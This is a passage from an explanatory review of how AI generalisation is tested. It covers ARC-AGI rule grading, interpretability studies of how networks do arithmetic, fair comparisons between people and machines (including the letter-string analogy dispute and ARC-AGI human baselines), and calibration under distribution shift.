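The team then graded each rule by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule captures the idea that the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but misses that idea, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example, so it counted as unintended rather than incorrect,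 even though it gave the wrong answer on the test. One person graded each rule and another reviewed the grade. When four people independently graded 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed 84.8 percent of the time on average.

The next table shows the kinds of rule behind right and wrong grids when the models could use Python. The figures are percentages, and the remaining rules were missing or unclear.

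| Solver | Right grid: intended | Right grid: unintended | Right grid: incorrect | Wrong grid: intended | Wrong grid: unintended | Wrong grid: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 52.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemini, text | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 25.3 | 65.3 |
| Claude, text | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 29.6 | 20.8 | 36.1 |
| o3, images | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 27.6 | 18.2 | 45.9 |
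| Gemini, images | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 20.1 | 5.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude, images | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 71.4 |
| People, images | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | – | – | – |

About 27 percent of o3's correct answers to text puzzles came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. The human figure rises to 9 percent without the many rules that the team could not classify. Moskvichev's study did not record people's rules for wrong grids.

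Unintended rules, which fitted every example but missed the intended concept, also led to more wrong answers on the test grid. The percentages imply that o3 gave an intended rule for 275 text puzzles and solved 264 of them (96 percent), and that it gave an unintended rule for 137 and solved 76 (55 percent).

Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 percent. The gap was wider for Gemini, at 23.5 and 5.8 percent. The models often misread the images, for instance by getting the grid size wrong, and such errors affected 49 to 77 percent of the answers the team could assess. Even on text, accuracy was a poor measure of how often a model found the intended rule. Claude stated the intended rule for 276 puzzles, one more than o3, although o3 got 99 more grids right.

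These models are now well behind the best. Beger and colleagues did not grade the rules of newer ones, but they ran a smaller test on GPT-5.2, replacing the digits in ARC-AGI puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". Accuracy on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77.2 to 63.2 percent in one run and from 80.8 to 67.1 percent in another. The change doesn't affect any puzzle's intended rule, so GPT-5.2 evidently relied to some extent on the usual digits. It may have used their numerical order, or it may have had more practice with grids of digits.

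### Whether the stated rule is the one used

A model might use one rule to find an answer and then state a different one. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule would produce the grid that the model gave. For every model, it did in more than 90 percent of cases. When several rules produce the same grid, a match is weak evidence that the model used the one it stated. For example, a model that picked the middle colour but reported Claude's odd rule would pass the check. A match is much stronger evidence when an odd rule would produce an odd mistake and the model makes that mistake. Over half of o3's wrong answers to text puzzles came with an unintended rule, and its rules nearly always matched its grids, so many of those rules probably describe what it did.

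A model can give a different rule when it is given the same puzzle again. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text puzzles three times, and each model's rule got the same grade all three times in only about 55 percent of cases. Each grade therefore describes one answer rather than a fixed rule that the model uses for that puzzle.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, propose relying less on what a model reports and more on how it responds to controlled changes. Some changes, such as recolouring a grid, should not affect the solution. Others alter the relation that matters, and the answer should change to match. An evaluator can also add an example that contradicts part of the model's current rule and see whether the model revises that part. A model that retries until something works would also change its answer, so Kim and Kim want evaluators to fix the number of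 attempts and check that the revision fits the new evidence. They do not report an experiment of this kind. Even a model that passed could be using a different rule that produces the same responses to the chosen changes.

### A rule in a network's weights

Researchers with access to a network's weights can look for the rule directly. The classic example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained small networks on part of the table of answers for operations like this one. The networks soon got all the training cases right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if they had memorised the answers. After much more training, they began to get the withheld cases right too, which the researchers called "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*,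 recount that one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network had learned. It was a small transformer that added the numbers 0 to 112 modulo 113, and it had trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It represents each number $a$ as an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, for a handful of whole numbers $k$. It then combines the two numbers using the school identity

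$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)-\sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

and a similar one for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ gets a score that is roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With $k=1$ alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. Adding terms with other values of $k$ widens the gap.

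Nanda's team tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. The network failed when they removed the few frequencies it used, but did no worse when they removed the others. They found that the general algorithm had been growing for some time while the network still failed on withheld sums. The network's score on those sums jumped once training had removed most of the memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, which favoured the general algorithm because it was more compact. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks usually become simpler at this stage.

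The network learned a rule that covers sums outside its training data. But the rule works only for the 113 numbers that have their own entries in the network.

### Heuristics in large language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four larger models (two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic in a much less tidy way. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted the component as important if this changed the answer a great deal. In the smaller Llama model, the important components accounted for 96 percent of performance on such problems, by the team's measure. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

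Most of these neurons followed simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made those answers more likely. One such neuron cannot determine the answer, but several together can. Suppose one favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

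The researchers could match 91 percent of the most important neurons to a pattern from their list. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and lowered it by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics was usually not the cause of a mistake, but those heuristics supported the right answer less strongly. In Pythia, whose developers had saved copies throughout training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of a later switch to a general algorithm.

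Researchers still disagree about how language models add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes one camp that finds algorithms in the models and another that finds heuristics. According to *Close enough?* (2026), some models represent numbers along a helix and add by combining positions on it, and some have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a model's representation of each digit in an answer also reflects the carry from the previous column, as column addition requires.

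The two explanations may partly describe the same thing. A feature that repeats every ten numbers can be part of a helix and also serve as a heuristic for the last digit. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied process a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes it harder to learn the column method that children use. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) presents evidence that a model can also use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. Standard circuit-discovery methods can merge these mechanisms into a single circuit that scores about as well as the separate ones, so a score like 96 percent does not show that there is only one mechanism.

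### Predicting success on unfamiliar inputs

Looking inside a model is useful for OOD testing if it helps to predict the model's answers on new kinds of input. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested this with a version of Marcus's puzzle. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers to judge strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like "(())", while every unacceptable string had unequal numbers. Two rules therefore fit the data, one comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other checking the nesting. The two rules disagree on a string like "())(", which has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

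Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier symbols it uses. Some networks had heads that tracked the nesting of familiar strings, and these networks were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But the heads did not always cause this. When the researchers disabled the attention patterns, some networks got worse on unfamiliar strings, while others improved because one type of head had been lowering their accuracy. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average. An experiment on familiar data could therefore miss a component that strongly affects performance on unfamiliar data.

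In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B were correct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price was within a given range. The researchers first found where the model represents the comparison between the price and the limits. They then copied this part of its activity from a new question into questions it had already answered correctly. If the resulting answers were the ones the copied comparison should produce, they predicted that the model had answered the new question correctly.

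Each method's score is how often it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Changing the currency lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.63 for the model's own confidence, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 for the new method. The new method scored highest in eight of ten such tests. However, researchers can use it only if they already know which intermediate steps a task involves. Its lead was small on general exam questions, which have few steps in common.

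de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, needed less prior knowledge. They gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4 percent for digits, 36.4 for English words, 17.9 for Spanish and 6.8 for Italian. For each format, they identified the 1 percent of units that contributed most to the answer. On average, about a quarter of the units for English sums were also among those for digits, compared with about an eighth for Italian. Models with more overlap did better on English sums, with a correlation of 0.75.

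When a model barely used its digit circuit on a sum written in words, it almost always got the sum wrong, but using the circuit did not guarantee a correct answer. In English, the uncertainty in the model's answer predicted whether it was correct as well as the circuit overlap did, and in Spanish and Italian it predicted this better. If the digit circuit is a collection of heuristics, reusing it shows only that the model applies the same heuristics to sums in words.

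In image classifiers, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared the circuits that a network uses for the same object in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for object $i$ in one style and the circuit for object $j$ in another. With $c$ kinds of object, the network's score is

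$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}S_{ij}.$$

If the two "dog" circuits and other matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.8, and mismatched pairs such as "dog" and "horse" average 0.3, the score is 0.5. Across 48 networks, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by OOD accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard similarity measures. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the score will rank networks correctly, given enough sampled styles. But the proof assumes that a network with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher average score, which is the main point in question. They support this assumption with experiments on three image collections, and it may not hold for other shifts, such as images from a new hospital.

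### Two kinds of system or a scale

Marcus's argument suggests that a pattern learner and a system with an abstract rule are different kinds of thing. That is plausible for the rules themselves, since no rule lies halfway between counting brackets and checking how they nest. Most of the bracket networks also followed one rule or the other on unfamiliar strings, with few in between.

A single system can use both general rules and simple heuristics. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Beckmann and Queloz describe how it made legal moves even in parts of the game that its developers had left out of training. Researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they changed a disc in that internal representation, its moves changed to match. Near the end of a game, though, the model seemed to rely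 less on the board and perhaps more on heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz therefore suggest asking which mechanism handles a particular task, instead of classifying the whole model. On this view, systems differ in how much they rely on general rules.

A bag of heuristics is harder to classify because, with enough accurate heuristics, a model could get every sum up to 1,000 right, just like a model that adds column by column. The difference would show on longer numbers, where a neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 would not help. Even there, errors would not prove that a model uses heuristics. *Close enough?* describes a model whose answers to ten-digit sums tend to be off by one because noise disturbs the carry, which could also happen to a model that follows the right procedure.

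The choice of method also affects whether researchers find differences in kind or in degree. Beger and colleagues sorted rules into three categories, so they were bound to find differences in kind. De Varda and colleagues measured overlap, which is a matter of degree. The work on modular addition showed both. The network's final algorithm differs in kind from a table of memorised sums, but the network moved gradually from one to the other, and for a while it contained both. Nobody has yet described a leading language model in that much detail, and outsiders cannot try because the companies do not release the weights.

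## Equal conditions for people and machines

A test result depends on the test conditions as well as the test-taker's ability. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, what a person or system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. Cheating can raise a student's performance above their competence, and nerves can lower it.

Evaluators can credit a system with an ability it lacks, as with the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token. They can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a system lacks an ability when something irrelevant made it fail. The second mistake matters most when they compare AI systems with people, because the same test can present different obstacles to each.

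### Lessons from infants and chimpanzees

Researchers who study infants and animals have long faced this problem. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but may just have poor control of their hands. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall.

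Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may not suit English sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which suggests that the vocal tract was not the main obstacle.

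Firestone wants researchers to compare people and machines under equal conditions, and describes three ways to do it. One is to give the machine human limits. Classifiers read exact pixel values, which the human eye blurs. That may be partly why a classifier can mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the photograph that are too small for people to see. These mistakes had seemed to show that classifiers see very differently from people. When Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the retina in front of several classifiers, the changes that fooled the classifiers also made the cat look more like a dog to people. People who saw the picture briefly called it a dog too.

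Researchers can equalise conditions by giving people the same limits as a machine. Some classifiers label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the classifiers more often than expected by chance.

A fair comparison sometimes requires different test materials for people and machines. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks past a certain size. Classifiers' accuracy seemed to decline gradually when researchers chose the pieces using people's results, but it also dropped sharply when they chose the pieces using the classifiers' own results.

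Firestone thought that one difference between people and machines would remain after all these adjustments. People can easily judge whether two abstract shapes are the same, but nine classifiers did little or no better than guessing. The researchers who ran that test blamed the networks' design, in which information flows only forwards. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues found that feedback may not be necessary for such visual reasoning tasks (*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, 2021). Even when a fair test shows that certain systems fail, explaining why takes further experiments.

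### Task demands and unequal preparation

A task demand is something a test requires in addition to the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, an evaluator testing whether a language model follows English grammar could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. Or the evaluator could check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank (2024) studied this kind of difference in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. According to Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the probabilities often gave better results than the question. A model can apparently keep track of grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

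People may also get more preparation than models. In "The dog that the cats chase barks", the verb "barks" has to agree with "dog", although "cats" is nearer. One study found that people handled difficult sentences of this type better than language models, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompts. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of clauses than the people had faced.

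Limited computation is another possible obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a question internally for as many rounds as the researchers choose. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few rounds its top answer was "jars", and after more rounds it was "glow sticks", which is correct. This is a reason for caution about the chess results described earlier, since most of those models ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

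Millière and Rathkopf accuse researchers of a human-centred bias. They say researchers look for hidden reasons when a language model succeeds but tend to take its failures at face value, and that some dismiss a model's method merely because people would solve the problem differently. The small network that did modular addition with cosines used a method unlike any taught at school, but it worked for every sum in its range. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general it is, so they would not count a table of memorised sums as competence.

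Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". A defender of a model could therefore blame every failure on conditions that were less than ideal, and then no result would count against the model. Their account suggests checking that removing the supposed obstacle improves performance, as it should, and that the obstacle is separate from the ability under test. Researchers can check the first by experiment, but they often disagree about the second because it depends on what they think the ability consists of.

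### The letter-string dispute

Both checks were at issue in a dispute over letter-string analogies, a type of puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 university students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that these tests could not establish this, and reported that GPT-3 did poorly when they shuffled the alphabet, for example into one containing the sequences *b f z t n* and *p d i c s*.

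If *b f z t* becomes *b f z n*, then *p d i c* should become *p d i s*, because *s* follows *c* in this alphabet. Someone who fell back on the ordinary alphabet would answer *p d i d*.

*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested the idea more systematically by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replacing the letters with symbols. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the GPT models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) then added harder letter strings and two other kinds of analogy: digit matrices, which are grids of numbers with one missing, and story problems, which involve choosing which of two stories is more like a third. The table gives accuracy in percent, with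 the letter-string figures averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings | 75.4 | 45.2 |
| Letter strings with one complication | 35.8 | 27.1 |
| Digit matrices, last number missing | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Digit matrices, any number missing | 77.1 | 47.7 |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78 | 100 |
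| Stories, right answer listed second | 78 | 72 |

Unequal preparation probably does not explain the letter-string results. The people got a practice problem with its solution. Lewis and Mitchell also tried giving the models a solved example in the prompt, but the models did better with a shorter prompt.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the obstacle was counting. They argued that a solver has to work out the positions of *t* and *n* in the shuffled list to see what changed between *b f z t* and *b f z n*, and that language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 solved 21.7 percent of these puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, although nobody told it to use code for counting. When the researchers told it not to run code, it solved 22.5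 percent. Letting GPT-4 reason in words first helped, but less than code did.

An example from Webb and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper supports their explanation. In one type of puzzle, GPT-4 had to add a letter two places further on. It got nine out of ten wrong, and used code to measure the gap only for the one it got right.

Lewis and Mitchell disagreed that the puzzles require counting. They argued that a solver only has to know which letter comes next, and their checks had shown that GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly in the altered alphabets. Webb and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 could identify the distance between two letters only 10.8 percent of the time, even when the letters were at most two places apart. These findings are compatible, because naming the letter after *t* only requires finding *t* in the list and reading the next letter. Solving a puzzle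 also requires noticing that the change from *t* to *n* was a move of one place.

Besides counting, the code replaced each letter with its position in the shuffled alphabet. This turned the first pair of strings into 6 7 8 9 and 6 7 8 10, and the new string into 21 22 23 24. Because the unfamiliar alphabet became an ordinary number puzzle, the experiment cannot show whether the counting or the conversion helped. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 produced the conversion itself. This is a reasonable defence of the whole system, including its code tool, but a weaker defence of the claim that the language model alone could already reason with any alphabet.

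Both positions need qualifying. Webb and colleagues accept that people do not count letters by writing code, and that models might still rely on remembered material in other kinds of reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell found that people also did badly once the letter strings became complicated, and they had not tested models trained to reason at length. Counting does not obviously explain GPT-4's trouble with the digit matrices, but another task demand may. A language model learns to produce the next piece of text, which gives it an advantage when the missing number is the last one but not when it is in the middle.

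Results from newer models have made the original argument largely outdated. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles, half involving neighbouring letters and half involving letters two places apart. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Solver | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
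|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People, in Webb's study | – | 51.5 |

GPT-4's failure therefore did not reveal a permanent limit of language models. But the test used a single shuffled alphabet, and puzzles of this type have been online since 2023, so training on them may have raised the scores. Some of the low scores may also understate the models' ability. On puzzles that involve repairing a sequence, Qwen got only 3 percent right with letters two places apart, and GLM got 7 percent. The marking accepted only one answer to each puzzle, although some have another defensible answer. For example, if *b f g h i* becomes *e f g h i* in the ordinary alphabet, the intended rule is to repair the sequence, but "change the first letter to *e*" also fits. In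 the 2024 version of Webb's study, GPT-4 with code got all ten of the harder repair puzzles wrong, and every answer followed an alternative rule of this kind. Long and colleagues did not check how many of their models' errors also followed such rules.

### What a human baseline measures

The human score in a comparison depends on who takes the test. Webb's study tested students, while Lewis and Mitchell recruited paid volunteers online, who did better on simple letter strings with the ordinary alphabet. The GPT models' scores were similar in both studies, so GPT-3 beat the average person in Webb's study, while GPT models generally scored below the average person in Lewis and Mitchell's.

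Researchers can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. A published baseline can encourage this. The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, for example, gave the human panel a score of 100 percent, which meant only that at least two people had solved at least part of every puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online critique, estimates that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each semi-private puzzle solved it, which would put the average person's score between 48 and 53 percent. The 98 percent listed for ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score on 100 puzzles, so comparing the two figures would suggest that ARC-AGI-2 was easier for people, although its designers had made it harder.

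The critique suggests several reasons for the low average. Some puzzles may have more than one defensible answer. Testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones. And a puzzle that very few people can solve may still pass the two-person rule by luck.

The ARC Prize Foundation used a similar rule for ARC-AGI-3. Ten people tried each game, and the game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The foundation describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans. Suppose that only one person in ten can finish a certain game. The chance that at least two of ten random testers finish it is

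$$1-0.9^{10}-10\times0.1\times0.9^{9}\approx 0.26.$$

About a quarter of such games would therefore qualify. Six or more testers finished many of the games, so these very hard ones are probably a minority. The rule shows that each game can be finished by some people on their first try, but not that any one person could finish them all.

The benchmark's human baseline also excludes people who fail, because it is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. Suppose four of ten testers complete a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. With an even number of finishers, the foundation takes the higher of the two middle values, so the baseline is 40. Under the benchmark's formula, these four would score 115, 115, 100 and 64 percent, and the other six would score 0. The ten testers would average 39 percent, although the human baseline corresponds to 100.

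OpenAI estimated from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. The private games are harder, so the average there is probably lower. A model that scores 60 percent on the public games may do better than the average tester but still be below the official human baseline.

The average may understate what people can do. Testers had about 20 minutes for each game, but unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, so many people probably gave up early. The foundation excluded some testers who had rushed through the games, but boredom and tiredness can affect the others too. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. Models face a different limit in the official ARC-AGI-3 test, where the foundation stops them after five times the baseline number of actions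 on a level.

### The harness dispute of July 2026

OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

Two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the amount of text it wrote to a sixth. They keep the model's reasoning and summarise old moves. Human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next, so these settings arguably made the conditions more equal.

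In April, the ARC Prize Foundation explained that it used such a plain harness to measure a model's own ability, not the ingenuity of people who had studied the games. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. On a version of one game, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without it. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

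That conclusion is too strong for this example. The game with the 97.1 percent score was not one of the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness helped on at least one new game, but the example does show that such help is unreliable. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) provides better evidence. It describes a system that averaged 59.4 percent on the public games in a single run but scored 16.53 percent on the hidden competition games, although part of the drop will be because the hidden games are harder.

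Responding to OpenAI, Chollet objected to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He also accepts that different companies' models may then run under different settings, as long as the settings and cost are clearly reported.

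Under this rule, OpenAI's two settings are fair, but a harness with hand-written game strategies is not. The foundation's later tests report a score with each model's own memory settings alongside a standard score, so readers can see how much the settings affect the result. The rule does not cover training on look-alike games, which a company could do while still using ordinary settings.

The Decoder's headline comparison also appears to mix scores from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent is from the public games, while the 30.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 appears to be an official score, and the foundation's official scores come from the harder semi-private games. The choice of games can make a large difference. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones.

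Input format, like memory, can differ between people and models. People see a coloured picture of each game, while a model may receive 4,096 numbers. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. With numbers alone, it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and it needed 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. The human baseline is about 10. This was a single trial, so the exact figures mean little. On the ConceptARC puzzles, however, models did far better with text than with images. The format that suits people may therefore hinder one model and help another, so evaluators need to try more than one format.

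### What a fair report has to state

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They found weaknesses in how designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers, and these weaknesses undermined the conclusions researchers drew.

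The letter-string dispute depends partly on how analogical reasoning is defined. If it includes keeping track of positions in a new alphabet, GPT-4 lacked part of the ability, but if it means only seeing that two changes are alike, poor counting may have hidden the ability. More test puzzles cannot settle which definition is right, so researchers have to choose one and defend it before they interpret the scores.

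A report that compares people with AI systems should therefore state:

- **The ability and the other demands.** Say what the test measures and what else it requires, such as counting or reading a grid of numbers. If possible, give a second result with those demands removed.
- **What each side received.** List the instructions, examples, practice, format, tools, memory and limits on time or actions, for people as well as for models.
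- **What the human score means.** Say who took part, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and whether the figure is an average, a median of those who finished, or a level that any two people reached. Include the people who failed.
- **The version of the test and the harness.** Name the set of test items, the settings and the cost, and say whether anyone adjusted the system after seeing similar items.
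- **The marking.** Say how many times each system ran, how uncertain the scores are, and whether a defensible answer that the designers did not intend counts as wrong.

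## Confidence, goals and conduct outside training

Even a fair test of accuracy leaves out much of what users need to know. Suppose a system for reading scans is right 70 percent of the time at a new hospital. Doctors can tell which scans to check if the system reports low confidence on most of the scans it gets wrong, but not if it is 95 percent confident about everything. A system that takes actions, such as writing and running code, can also do its task skilfully and still cause harm. To trust such a system, people need evidence that its confidence matches its accuracy in unfamiliar settings, and that its goals and conduct remain acceptable there.

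### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping answers with similar stated confidence. Suppose group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers. Let $\text{acc}_b$ be the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ their average confidence. The expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|.$$

Here is an invented classifier that reads 100 scans at each of two hospitals.

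| Stated confidence | Scans | Right at hospital A | Right at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 45 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 24 |

At hospital A, the classifier is right on 95 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second, which matches its stated confidence, so its calibration error is 0. At B, it is right on 75 and 60 percent, and the error is $0.6\times0.20+0.4\times0.10=0.16$. Its accuracy has dropped from 85 to 69 percent, but its average stated confidence is still 85 percent.

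A calibration error of zero does not make confidence useful. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model can achieve it by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. At hospital A, that would mean saying "85 percent" about every scan. Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-z_i)^2,$$

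where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. At A, our classifier scores 0.1125, while one that always says 85 percent scores 0.1275. But a model can also improve its Brier score just by getting more answers right, so the score does not measure calibration alone.

### Calibration under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether good calibration on ordinary data carries over to shifted data. They made 80 damaged versions of two image collections, ImageNet and the simpler CIFAR-10, using the kinds of blur, noise and weather that Hendrycks and Dietterich had applied to photographs. The table gives calibration errors across those versions, a quarter of which had an error above the upper quartile.

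| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained network's confidence by a single constant, which researchers choose using held-out data from the training distribution. It worked well on uncorrupted images, but calibration error rose sharply as corruption increased. On advertising data with scrambled categories, it gave a worse Brier score than no adjustment.

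An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, did better, probably because predictions that match on familiar pictures often differ on strange ones, which lowers the average confidence. Five networks provided most of the benefit. Making a single network wider did not help, so the ensemble's advantage did not come just from having more parameters.

Calibration got worse under every method as the distribution shift increased. With most methods, a classifier of handwritten digits also gave confident answers when shown pictures that weren't digits.

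### What language models say about their confidence

An image classifier produces a probability for each label. Companies often don't reveal the equivalent numbers for their language models, so researchers ask the models to state their confidence as a percentage. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 models and 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions required careful calculation, spatial reasoning or knowledge of a particular word in a well-known book. Others were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

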